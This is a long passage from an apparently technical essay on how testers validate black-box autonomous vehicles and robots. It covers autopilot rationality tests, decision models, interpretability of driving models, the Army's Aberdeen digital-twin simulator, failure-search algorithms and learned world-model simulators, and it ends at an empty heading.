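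Developers can also design a machine to be easy to test. An early paper on flight computers, *Design for Validation*, proposes building systems that engineers can validate rigorously. In particular, a system's reliability shouldn't depend directly on any quantity that nobody can measure accurately. Littlewood and Strigini similarly recommend simple designs, small changes from one version to the next, and putting the functions that matter most for safety into separate, simple subsystems.

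### Autopilots that behave consistently

A bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold twenty, so engineers can test it with a heavy load and skip the lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software has no such continuity, because it fails on odd combinations of events and not when some identifiable strain becomes too great. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that developers should build this kind of consistency into self-driving cars. They want autopilots to have two properties:

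- **Rationality.** An autopilot that passes a difficult test will also pass easier versions of it. If it can safely pull out in front of a car 30 metres away, it can do so when the car is 50 metres away.
- **Determinacy.** An autopilot that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if it started from any point along the way.

If an autopilot has both properties, testers can save a lot of work. They can calculate the smallest gap in traffic the car could safely use, given how fast it accelerates and brakes, and test the car with gaps around that size. Success shows that it can also handle all larger gaps and every position it passed through during the manoeuvre.

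Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots on merging, changing lanes and crossing junctions. Four were made up of separate modules and four used AI from end to end. Five of the eight were not rational. All four AI autopilots had accidents or broke rules in some tests after passing harder ones. This happened in 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of cases in the affected scenarios. One of these autopilots, LMDrive, merged successfully ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merging point. When the testers added another car ten metres behind that one, which should have made no difference, LMDrive stopped and waited for both to pass.

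None of the eight autopilots was determinate when accelerating, and only one was when braking. To stop from 27.5 metres per second, Apollo needed 26 metres more if it began braking at that speed than if it had begun at 30 and already slowed to 27.5. Another autopilot, Carla, crossed a junction safely, but when the testers started it partway through the same manoeuvre, it accelerated more gently and hit the oncoming car. A tester who had seen only the successful crossing would have had no reason to expect the collision.

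These results weaken the case for using a few hard tests to cover many situations. They come from open autopilots, so they don't show how commercial ones behave, but they mean testers can't assume consistency even in something as basic as braking. Li and colleagues conclude that strong safety guarantees will be impossible unless developers design autopilots to be testable. A developer can make braking determinate fairly easily, for example by having the car always brake at the same rate. But the researchers find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end AI autopilot.

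A failed test can prove that a black-box autopilot is not rational, but passed tests can't prove that it is, for the same reason that Moore's tester could never rule out the rogue turnstile. To prove it, testers would need evidence from the design. They also have to know what makes one test harder than another. They can work this out for gaps in traffic from distances and speeds, but not for a feature that they don't know the car relies on, such as the rise at the edge of the road.

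## Finding out how the system decides

Trials of a black-box system leave many questions unanswered, so testers have good reason to look inside it. Porter and colleagues propose obtaining a decision model, then verifying, validating and accrediting it.

Testers obtain a model by working out which information drives the machine's decisions. They verify it by predicting what the machine will do in particular situations and comparing those predictions with what the real decision software does. They validate it by repeating the comparison in increasingly realistic conditions, moving between simulation and live tests. An official can then accredit the model for a stated use. A soldier deciding whether to send a robot down a street can manage with a rougher model than a tester who wants to estimate how the machine would behave in conditions between those tested.

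An accurate decision model can still describe a bad machine, so Porter and colleagues recommend a cheap check for obvious flaws as soon as testers have a model. Showing that a way of deciding will fail takes much less evidence than showing that it will work. Suppose testers learn that a car finds the edge of the road by looking for painted lines. They can tell without a trial that it will fail on a dirt track. If the army wants it for dirt tracks, the developers should redesign it before anyone pays for more testing.

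The sequence doesn't eliminate the catch-22, because verification and validation still require a simulation or a live test. But if testers can obtain a model of how the system decides without using either, they will know what a simulation must contain before they build it. Whether they can do this depends on the system's design.

### Reading the design

Symbolic software works with items that mean something to people, such as "obstacle" or "speed". A neural network passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and the individual numbers may not mean anything to people. Software can also be modular, with separate parts that pass results to one another, or monolithic, with a single piece that handles everything from camera to steering.

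If software is symbolic and modular, testers can get a decision model by reading it. Suppose the car's program had a rule that the road ends where the ground rises by more than five centimetres. An attentive reader would soon notice, without a live test, that the rule doesn't cover drops such as cliffs.

Reading a program's rules is less useful when there are too many of them. Porter and colleagues note that developers often write large sets of rules for particular scenarios, which fail to generalise to others. A reader can understand every rule and still not foresee what the program will do in a situation that none of them covers.

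### Checking modules alone and then in chains

A hybrid design uses neural networks but confines each one to a module whose inputs and outputs people can understand. Porter and colleagues give the example of a vision system that recognises manufactured objects from any angle:

1. The first module takes the colour values of the pixels and finds the endpoints of edges.
2. The next joins edges into vertices, or corners.
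3. Another builds shapes from the vertices.
4. Another works out which shapes belong to the same object.
5. The last recognises the object from the arrangement of its shapes.

A separate module estimates how far away the object is.

Testers may not know how each network does its job, but they know what the job is, so they can make up inputs for it. For example, a wooden crate seen from one corner shows nine edges, seven vertices and three faces. Without a real crate, a camera or a test range, testers can enter the nine edges by hand and see whether the second module returns seven vertices. They can then give those vertices to the third module and see whether it returns three four-sided shapes.

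Porter and colleagues advise against assuming, as engineers often do, that modules that work separately will also work together, because errors can grow as they pass from one module to the next. For example, the first module might place the ends of the edges two pixels off, which is within its tolerance. The lines might then no longer meet, and the second module, which passed its own test on perfectly drawn edges, might report no vertices.

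After checking each module alone, testers should therefore check chains of modules. They should build one chain forward from the camera and another backward from the recognition module, adding one module at a time. If the recognition module recognises the crate from shapes the testers supply, but not from what the earlier modules supply, the fault is in the earlier modules' output.

This method could reveal the flaw in the car that relies on a rise at the edge of the road. If one of its modules received the height of the roadside as a number, testers would probably try negative heights as well as positive ones. They would find that a ten-metre drop doesn't register as an edge, even if nobody had thought of mountain roads.

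Testers can try the whole range of inputs only when a module has a few inputs with clear meanings. The first module in the vision system takes pixels, and there are far too many possible pictures to try. A hybrid design makes the black box smaller and moves it towards the sensors, but does not eliminate it.

### What testers can learn from recordings

If the software is one large neural network, testers have to feed in many inputs, record the outputs and infer which features matter. One common technique, salience mapping, highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the output.

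Such maps can mislead. On a street with kerbs, a map would probably highlight the kerb whether the car was detecting road edges or rises in the ground. Haugh and colleagues mention image-analysis systems that learned to distinguish American from Russian military equipment by how bright the picture was. This would be hard to see on a map, because brightness isn't confined to one part of the picture.

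Working from data also requires many realistic inputs. Recordings from real missions are a good source for a system that only labels what it is shown, but Porter and colleagues advise testers to match the recordings to the system's sensor, since neural networks can be sensitive to differences in resolution or format.

Recordings are much less useful for testing a machine that chooses what to look at next. If the software of the drone that flies round an object commands a turn that the footage doesn't follow, the later pictures come from places where the drone would not have been. The testers learn that the drone would turn, but not whether the new view would have settled the question or what the drone would have done next.

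Testers need a behavioural simulation or a live test to see the whole sequence of decisions, which brings back the catch-22. But recordings can still show what the drone's recognition software responds to, one decision at a time, and the builders of a simulation need to know that too.

### Measuring internal states

Engineers testing an engine measure its temperature and pressure as well as its speed, and testers can take similar internal measurements of software. Haugh and colleagues use the term "cognitive instrumentation" for any measurement of the internal states of the modules that make a system autonomous. The Department of Defense suggests logging sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings, and the path that led to each decision.

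Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the need for this with a crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian at night. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but taken no evasive action. Writing before the investigation was complete, they listed several possible reasons:

- The software mistook the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag.
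- It misjudged where the pedestrian was in relation to the road.
- It calculated that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time.
- It identified the hazard correctly but left the response to the human driver, because its designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

In all four cases, an observer would see a car that didn't stop, but each fault needs a different repair. To tell the faults apart, investigators need to know what the software registered, where it placed the object and what it predicted.

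These measurements do not yet explain the system's decisions, because a complete record is usually too complicated to understand and a small selection may omit whatever mattered. Haugh and colleagues observe that there are "many tricky steps" between listing the weights in layer 17 of a network and concluding that it recognises cats by their ears and colouring. They also point out that people want explanations for different purposes. A developer wants to find a fault, while a tester wants to predict behaviour or learn where the system stops being dependable, so an explanation that helps one may not help the other. Developers could design a machine to report its own reasons, but somebody would still have to check the reports against its internal states.

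In modular software, the obvious places to take measurements are the points where one module passes a result to another. In a monolithic network, Porter and colleagues say, it is unclear what to record apart from the inputs and the final output. As of 2025, the Department of Defense still warned that resources for instrumentation were lacking and that it might not make AI components understandable.

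### Developers who refuse access

All of this requires the developer's cooperation. Because the programmes they dealt with had refused to cooperate, Porter and colleagues argue that the Department needs rights to the decision software and the data it generates. They also want recording equipment to be a formal requirement from the start of a programme. They expect developers to resist, because sharing is against their interests, and the Department has historically lost such disputes. But the only alternatives they see are testing every situation, which is impossible, or accepting unknown risks.

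Developers have reasons for secrecy. Their algorithms may be their most valuable asset, and an enemy who obtained the recordings might reverse-engineer part of the machine. But these are reasons to guard the information carefully, and government testers already handle plenty of secrets.

### Inside driving software

Researchers now have better tools for interpreting neural networks than they did in 2020. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, whereas a feature is more likely to correspond to one, such as a car ahead. To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the scenes that activate it most. They can then switch it off or amplify it to see whether the autonomous vehicle's planned path changes.

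Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied this method to two driving models that score possible paths and choose the best. In one, called GTRS, features that responded to a car ahead also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. A car close in front often means a junction or a red light, and the model had learned to use this association. In the other, called iPad, removing the rear camera image made no difference to the features, and the camera had no measurable influence on the output.

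Testers need findings like these. The first suggests a test at a red light where no car is waiting, and the second suggests that a simulation for testing iPad could leave out the view behind the car. The researchers got both findings from recorded scenes, without a live test.

Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features in GTRS that seemed to do harm. Its overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and it stayed on the road more reliably. It also became more cautious, and its score for making progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. So the features do affect the driving, but they don't fully explain it. The autoencoder captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the network's activity, but inserting it had lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.496 before they switched off any features, so the small part it missed evidently affected the driving too.

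In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. They trained it on 250,000 driving samples from Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Groups of features matched the instruction in 98.3 per cent of scenes, though this is less impressive because the instruction was one of the planner's inputs. When the researchers tried different combinations of inputs, the instruction and recent motion alone accounted for two-thirds of the variation in the features.

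In a more demanding experiment, they edited pictures to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and noted which features changed. Separately, they amplified each of these features and measured the effect on braking. If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should become more active when a stop sign appears, and amplifying it should make the car brake harder. The directions of the two changes matched in 61 per cent of cases, when guessing would give about 50. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the picture explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. As with the drone footage, the planner's choices never affected the images it received next.

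### Robot arms that repeat a movement

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines whether an AI model controlling a robot arm locates the object in front of it or repeats a movement towards where the object used to be. The study covers five models that work from camera images and written instructions, and a sixth that takes no instructions.

Researchers recorded a model's internal activity during one task and injected it into the same model while it was processing a different scene and instruction. One model, π0.5, then followed the path from the old task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 attempts. If the injected activity had represented something like "pick up the cup", the arm should have looked for a cup in the new scene instead. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1 per cent for SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5.

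The researchers then used a real arm and moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position and either closed on empty air or picked up another block there.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to explaining behaviour in changed conditions. It also fits earlier tests, cited by Grant and colleagues, in which π0.5 succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time after testers moved objects slightly. However, those tests had already revealed the weakness without anyone looking inside the model. The 50 runs also used injected activity, so they don't show how often the arm would make the same mistake without it. Since the effect varied so much between models, testers would have to repeat the work for each one.

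Grant and colleagues also found that a seemingly accurate reading of a model's activity can leave out what the model needs to succeed. One autoencoder reproduced over 95 per cent of the variation in activity that the researchers had averaged across the steps of a movement. When they put this averaged version back into π0.5, the model's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent.

Interpretability research on robots is at an early stage, and *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that there had been relatively little of it. According to *RoboIRS* (2026), Swann and colleagues have since distinguished features that represent reusable movements from those that represent memorised episodes. This distinction could help testers, because a robot that relies on memorised episodes will probably do badly in new places.

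### Is this enough for a safety release?

None of these results would justify a safety release by itself. Before relying on a decision model, a range safety office would want testers to write down in advance what the machine would do in untried conditions, let it act on its own decisions, and count how many predictions were correct. The braking experiment is the closest to a scored prediction, and its result was only a little better than guessing.

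Safety offices also need to know what a machine won't do. Testers would have to know every internal feature that could make a vehicle swerve before they could show from those features that it will never swerve into a crowd. Motzkus and Bernhard say that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible, and they call a full understanding of how features interact "a largely open research problem".

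Looking inside the system is more useful for deciding what to test. The hard part of the road-edge problem was thinking of the rise, and interpretability research can supply such ideas, as it did with the car ahead and the traffic light. Testers can then check them by ordinary means. Finding a single dangerous dependency may also be enough to refuse a release, even if testers understand little else about the system.

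### What an understandable machine costs

Modular designs would make much of this easier, but developers have been moving away from them. Gagvani and colleagues describe how, over the past decade, separate modules for perception, planning and control have given way to "end-to-end" models, which go straight from sensor data to driving decisions. Companies such as Wayve already use these models on public streets. End-to-end models achieve the best results on some benchmarks, but Motzkus and Bernhard note that they lack the clear interfaces that used to let engineers test each module. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that fully symbolic systems typically perform worse than neural networks on specific tasks and are harder to optimise.

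A modular design doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Li and colleagues tested eight autopilots, four of them modular, and none of the eight accelerated consistently.

A military buyer may do better with a slightly less capable machine that testers can understand, because a more capable one is of little use if nobody will allow it to run. Haugh and colleagues expect that armed forces will often have to give up some capability for machines that are easier to understand and less likely to fail disastrously.

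Developers might give up less if they kept end-to-end training but made the outputs more informative. GTRS gives each path separate scores for traffic lights, collisions, staying on the road and so on, while iPad focuses on one overall score. Motzkus and Bernhard found GTRS easier to interpret because of its separate scores. For example, they could see that a car ahead was affecting the traffic-light score.

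## Simulating one real site in detail

Testers can try to do without a decision model by simulating one real test range as fully as possible. They survey the range and reproduce everything they can measure, so that they don't have to guess which features matter. If the simulation contained every feature of the range, it would include the ones the machine relies on. Engineers often call such a simulation a digital twin.

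Porter and colleagues reported in 2020 that some testers were already doing this with laser surveys of whole ranges. The US Army has since built a simulator of this kind at its Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland.

### From a laser survey to a simulated truck

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe how they made a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site for self-driving cars in California. They drove around the site and collected hundreds of gigabytes of data from cameras, a positioning system and lidar, which measures distance with reflected laser light. They turned the lidar measurements into a continuous surface that included every bump and crack in the road, the kerbs, the signs and the buildings. They covered this surface with textures from tens of thousands of photographs, and marked the lanes, crossings and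 speed limits.

To make a vehicle move realistically through this scenery, engineers also need a model of how it accelerates, brakes and turns. Off the road, they need a model of the ground too, because wheels sink into mud and lose their grip. *Modeling and Simulation of Autonomous Vehicular Systems at ERDC* (Song and Gates, 2025) describes an Army laboratory that combines terrain, vehicle dynamics and the interaction between wheels and soil in its simulations.

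Engineers then add sensor models, which calculate what each sensor would register from any position. A lidar model, for instance, follows each laser beam to the surface it hits and calculates how much light returns. *Advanced high-fidelity autonomy systems simulation* (Carrillo, Cecil and colleagues, 2022) presents Army tools that model lidar, radar, and visible and infrared cameras in this way.

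The last step is to connect the machine's real decision software. For an autonomous truck at Aberdeen, the connection works as a loop:

1. The simulator sends the software a GPS position and a set of lidar readings.
2. The software decides whether it is safe to move and sends a command for speed and direction.
3. A model of the truck calculates where that command would take it.
4. The simulator works out the position and lidar readings for the new location, and the loop starts again.

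The software's decisions therefore change what it senses next, as they must in a behavioural simulation.

### The Aberdeen simulator

*Tailoring the Digital Twin for Autonomous Systems Development and Testing* (Bergin, Carden and colleagues, 2023) explains why the Army wanted the simulator. Developers were delivering autonomous systems to the test centre only weeks before soldiers were due to try them in demonstrations. ATEC had to write safety releases for these demonstrations, but its testers had neither the time nor the money to run all the scenarios they needed, so they had to be cautious in what they released.

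The Army responded with the Autonomous Systems Test Capability, a project that ran from May 2020 to December 2022 and cost about $16 million. The article's main example is a convoy of heavy cargo trucks. A person drives the lead truck, and the others follow on their own at a set distance and stop for obstacles. This is a fairly narrow task for an autonomous vehicle, and the article doesn't cover armed vehicles or aircraft.

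In December 2021, the team put a real truck on a treadmill built for military vehicles. A person drove a virtual leading truck around a virtual copy of a three-mile track at Aberdeen. The real truck received the virtual truck's positions and followed it, with its wheels turning on the treadmill. The team had switched off the real truck's sensors and fed it simulated readings instead. The truck stopped when they put a virtual deer in its path.

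This tested the truck's software and brakes together without endangering anyone. It couldn't show whether the truck would detect a real deer, because it didn't use the real sensors.

The simulator also lets testers create faults that would be dangerous on a track. They can interrupt the radio link between trucks, corrupt a chosen percentage of the lidar readings, or reduce air brake pressure on a hill. When they blocked all radio messages, the following truck stopped completely for a moment.

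### Lidar that works too well in the rain

The Aberdeen team built its virtual world with Unreal Engine, a commercial program for making video games. Rain in a game only has to look real, and Unreal Engine does not accurately model how raindrops, snowflakes, fog and dust scatter a lidar's laser light. Bergin and colleagues report that simulated lidar in game engines therefore typically performs better in bad weather than real lidar does.

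An error in this direction is dangerous because a simulated truck might detect a person standing in fog whom the real truck's lidar would miss, and so pass a test it should fail.

To correct the error, the team used an Army program called the Virtual Autonomous Navigation Environment, which calculates how much light each surface reflects and how much the air absorbs or scatters. Engineers check each simulated sensor against the manufacturer's specifications, then against laboratory results, and then against the real sensor outdoors, first in clear weather and later in rain, fog, snow and dust. Manufacturers don't usually publish how their sensors perform at a given rate of rainfall, so the engineers search the literature and run field tests. They may have to adjust the model again when a manufacturer updates the sensor's built-in software.

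This work is slow, but it largely avoids the catch-22. Engineers can measure how a lidar behaves in fog by mounting it on a stand, without running an autonomous truck.

### Two and a half hours instead of ten weeks

Bergin and colleagues estimate that the simulator could have run a typical set of tests on an earlier system in 2.5 hours. On the track, the same tests took 8 to 10 weeks. They put the cost of the simulated version at one-fiftieth of the live one, with a saving of 3,200 gallons of fuel. This is the developers' own estimate, and two of them give a breakdown of it. Whitt and Bounker, in *The Use and Benefits of Modeling and Simulation with Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, base their figures on a convoy of four vehicles driving one lap of a track:

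| | Live track | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per hour | 3 | 400 |
| Hours of testing per day | 8 | 24 |
| Staff needed per day | 20 | 6 |
| Cost per day | $16,800 | $3,780 |
| Total cost | $914,400 | $18,900 |

At 400 runs an hour, 1,000 runs take 2.5 hours. On the track, at 120 runs a week, they would take a little over eight weeks.

The totals don't include the cost of building the simulator. They differ by about $895,000, so the Army would have to replace about eighteen sets of live tests to recover the project's $16 million. The simulator alone cost less than that, because the project also covered a separate safety kit for driverless vehicles. But Bergin and colleagues say simulation would reduce live testing, not replace it, which makes the real saving per test smaller. They also say the simulated runs would have uncovered what the track tests did, but they don't list the faults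 that each method found or would have found.

### The costs of a detailed copy

Porter and colleagues name three drawbacks of this approach. The first is the effort of setting it up. More than fifty people from over ten organisations worked on the Aberdeen simulator, according to Whitt and Bounker. However, a range only has to make the basic copy once, and can then use it for every vehicle tested there and share it with others. Fremont and colleagues offer theirs as a free download, and Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the University of Michigan has released a free copy of its test track.

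Some of the work has to be repeated for each new vehicle, which needs its own sensor models and a connection to its software. The developer has to hand over that software early enough for the results to be useful. In *M&S as the Key Enabler for Autonomy Development, Acquisition and Testing*, Brabbs, Lohrer and colleagues (2019) therefore argue that the Army must change how it develops and buys autonomous systems to get the full benefit of simulation.

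Porter and colleagues also warn that detailed simulations may run slower than real time. The Aberdeen figures are consistent with this, because the Army gets its speed by using many computers at once. Whitt and Bounker allow 15 minutes for a lap both on the track and in simulation, so running 400 laps an hour takes about a hundred simultaneous simulations. If more detailed sensor models made each lap take an hour, the Army would need four times as many computers to maintain that rate. Extra computers don't help with the truck on the treadmill, since its wheels and brakes work in real time and the simulation has to keep pace with them.

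Even a perfect copy of a range covers only the conditions at that range. A copy of a track in Maryland has no deserts or mountain roads. Testers can add snow, darkness or a deer, but these additions come from models, not from the survey. Each addition weakens the argument that they have copied everything.

### Is it possible to copy everything?

Surveyors have to choose what to measure. A laser survey captures the shape of a road very well, but a lidar reading also depends on how reflective the surface is and the angle at which the beam strikes it. *LiDARsim* (2020) attributes part of the gap between simulated and real lidar to simplified physics that ignores both. The more detailed lidar simulators that *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) describes need data on how each material scatters light. Two roads with the same shape can therefore produce different readings if one is wet, and a team that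 recorded only the shape would miss this difference even if nobody had decided it was unimportant.

Testers can reply that they only need to copy the signals that would reach the machine's sensors, not the whole range. Bergin and colleagues similarly say that a digital twin should model the environment "as the machine perceives it". This is much more achievable, and testers can check their progress without a decision model. A person drives the vehicle around the range while its sensors record, and the simulator generates readings for the same route. If the two sets of readings were identical, the software would have the same information in both cases, and testers wouldn't need to know how it used that information.

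In practice the readings always differ a little, so testers have to decide which differences they can tolerate. To do that, they again need to know what the software relies on. A neural network might be unaffected by a sky of the wrong colour but react to a slight blur at the edge of the road.

They can get part of the answer by running the software on both sets of readings. *UniSim* (2023) describes an early simulator that rebuilds scenes from recorded drives. The researchers gave a driving system real and simulated images of the same scenes, then compared which objects it detected, how it expected them to move, and what path it planned for the next five seconds. If the outputs match, the flaws in the simulated images evidently don't matter to that system in those scenes, even if nobody knows which features it uses.

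This weakens the catch-22 considerably, because a human can do all the driving. But it only works for scenes somebody has recorded, so recordings from streets with kerbs wouldn't show that the car in the earlier example fails at cliffs.

Surveys also miss anything that moves or changes. Grass grows over the edge of a track, and ruts deepen as vehicles use it. No laser scan of Aberdeen can show how a deer will behave when a truck approaches, so someone has to think of including a deer and decide how it moves. Copying a site in detail therefore removes much of the guesswork about its fixed features but little of the rest.

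### Searching the copy for failures

Even with a good simulator, testers can't run every possible scenario, so they often use a program to look for the ones in which the machine fails. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reviews many such programs. Most of them score each simulated run by how close it came to failure, using a measure such as the shortest distance between the car and a pedestrian. The program changes something about the surroundings, such as the moment when the pedestrian steps out, and checks whether the new run comes closer to failure. It concentrates on the most dangerous changes but still tries some quite different ones in case they lead to other failures.

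The Aberdeen simulator includes a tool called RAPT, which looks for conditions in which a small change turns success into failure. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates RAPT on a simulated underwater vehicle that must reach a point and return before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles are in the way, and RAPT can move each one north or south and east or west, so each layout is a set of six numbers.

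After some initial runs, RAPT estimates how the vehicle would perform in untried layouts and how uncertain each estimate is. It then picks layouts where performance seems to change sharply or the uncertainty is large. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the six numbers would take a million runs. If a mission lasted three hours and the software could not run faster than real time, one computer would need about 340 years. A targeted search can find many of the important layouts in far fewer runs, and the range can then use its scarce live trials on those.

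Fremont and colleagues tried the whole process on a real car. In their simulation of GoMentum Station, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The team then repeated selected cases on the real track with a pedestrian dummy. In cases that had been unsafe in simulation, 5 of the 8 track runs were also unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. In cases that had been safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent of the track runs were safe.

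So the search found real dangers, including a collision, before the team tested the real car with the dummy. But the simulated and real results agreed only roughly. In one case, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres away from the pedestrian, while the real one came within 1.94 metres of the dummy. The team also tested on the same site it had simulated, where a detailed simulation should be most accurate.

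### Why finding no failures proves little

Testers can use the track to check any failure that a search finds. The machine may still be unsafe if the search finds none, because a search can miss failures in several ways.

RAPT varies only what testers tell it to vary, so it could move square obstacles around for years without revealing that the vehicle can't detect round ones.

Even when testers have included the right factors, there may be too many combinations to test. If a pedestrian can do any of ten things each second, there are 10²⁰ ways to spend twenty seconds crossing the road. A score can guide the search through these only if runs get gradually worse as they approach a failure. With the combination lock described earlier, thirteen correct presses out of fourteen score the same as none, so the score can't guide the search.

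Errors in the simulator can also hide a failure. If simulated lidar works perfectly in fog, a search of the simulator will miss cases where the real truck hits someone because fog degrades its lidar.

Corso and colleagues describe ways to measure how thorough a search has been, such as finding the largest gap between the conditions it has tried. These measures show how well the search has covered the factors that testers chose, but they can't reveal a missing factor.

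Testers can also estimate how often failures would happen in real use. For rare failures, they use importance sampling, in which they make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then correct for this. They count each failure as p/q, where p is the probability of that run's conditions in real life and q is their probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these values divided by the total number of runs.

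Suppose a pedestrian steps out suddenly at 1 crossing in 10,000, and testers make this happen in half of 1,000 simulated crossings. The car hits the pedestrian in 100 of those 500 runs and has no other accidents. Each failure counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is

100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000 crossings. With ordinary random runs, the testers would have needed about 50,000 to see a single failure.

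The method saves a great deal of computing, but it depends on knowing p. If pedestrians actually step out at 1 crossing in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, even though every simulated run was accurate. For a battlefield, testers may have no data to estimate p from. In its summary of this research, the Stanford AI Lab says it is an unsolved problem how sure testers can be that a system is safe when they have found no failures.

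### Rebuilding scenes from recorded drives

Copying a place takes much less effort now than when Porter and colleagues complained about it. Many researchers use a technique called Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. A program adjusts the blobs until pictures of them match the original camera images. It can then draw the scene from positions where no camera has been, and newer versions can also generate lidar readings.

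*Instant NuRec* (2026) can rebuild a driving scene in about 1.5 seconds, where an earlier method took about 75 minutes. The researchers ran five versions of a driving system in scenes from both methods, and the versions ranked in the same order. This agreement between two simulators doesn't show that either matches reality. *Apollo World* (2026) combines several drives through the same streets to rebuild whole blocks, so a simulated car can take a continuous trip through them instead of repeating a short clip.

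These scenes look more realistic than those from a game engine, but they deteriorate when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, because the cameras did not capture what is there. *RECAST* (2026) deals with a similar problem with the other vehicles in a scene. If the cameras passed a parked van on only one side, there are no images of the other side, and the resulting visual errors can disturb the driving software being tested.

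A car that drives as expected stays near the recorded route, where the simulated pictures are good. If it swerves or mounts the pavement, it enters an area where the pictures are worst, and testers can't easily tell whether the software or the pictures caused its next mistake.

### Simulators that learn from video

Other researchers train a neural network to generate scenes instead of copying a real place. The network, often called a world model, learns from large amounts of video to predict what a camera will see next, given what the robot does. Testers can give it a single picture of a scene, connect a robot's software, and let the network generate the rest.

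Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using the company's video generator, Veo. They trained Veo further on recordings of a two-armed robot, then used it to predict how well eight versions of the robot's software would perform five tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl. They checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

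In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. The researchers then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. For the best version of the software, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, but this is based on only a handful of conditions. Ranking error, which is based on the gaps in real success rate between conditions that the simulator put in the wrong order, was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the simulator misordered only conditions of similar difficulty.

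But the success rates themselves were too low. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling something else.

The researchers also looked for dangerous behaviour. They generated a scene with a person's hand near a red block and told the robot to grab the block quickly. The simulated robot touched the hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it. The real robot did the same when the team recreated both situations with props. This is a good use for an imperfect simulator, because it gave the testers specific dangers to check without putting anybody's hand at risk.

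Several later simulators also rank robot software well. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight robot control programs in a learned simulator, and the resulting ranking closely matched one from real robots. This took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end AI chip. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the simulator's results had a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates across six programs and 540 runs. But the simulator was given each program's sequence of movements in advance and only had to predict the result. The programs never reacted to the simulated pictures, so this was a less demanding test than a behavioural simulation.

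Predicting how often a robot will succeed is harder than predicting which robot will do best. Veo's predicted success rates were too low, but those in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly too high, and both learned simulators compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one cause of such overestimates is that learned simulators sometimes show a robot completing a task after its grip has failed. The paper's own simulator reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, but this error was measured against a conventional simulator, not real robots.

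These errors matter more to a safety office than to a developer. A developer choosing between two versions only needs the right ranking. An official deciding whether a robot may work near people needs to know how often it will hurt somebody, and an error of seven percentage points is far too large for that. Since some estimates are too high and others too low, the official can't apply a standard correction.

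The rankings may also be less reliable for new systems. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar software may misjudge software that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. A new black-box system could easily do either.

The most ambitious example for cars is Waymo's world model (Waymo, 2026), which generates both camera images and lidar readings. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the traffic, or describe a new scene in words. Because the model builds on a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge variety of videos, it can show situations Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo says its scenes also stay realistic further from the recorded route than reconstructed scenes do. The announcement gives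 no figures for how well the car's behaviour in these scenes predicts its behaviour on real roads.

A simulator like this isn't limited to the conditions at one site, but it lacks the survey that made the copy of a site believable. A tester could ask it for a mountain road with a drop at the side. If the car drove over the edge, the tester would have found the flaw without endangering anyone. If the car stayed on the road, the tester would have to find out whether the generated lidar readings had shown the drop as a real sensor would, or the network had filled in something more like a kerb.

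## Checking a simulation against a few live runs

Testers eventually have to compare any simulation with the real machine. They might drive a car down a few real streets, run the same drives in the simulation, and see how far the results differ. Armed forces use such comparisons to decide whether a simulation is good enough to rely on. Statisticians instead use them to measure the simulation's average error and subtract it from its results, so nobody has to decide that the simulation is good.

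### What the American rules require

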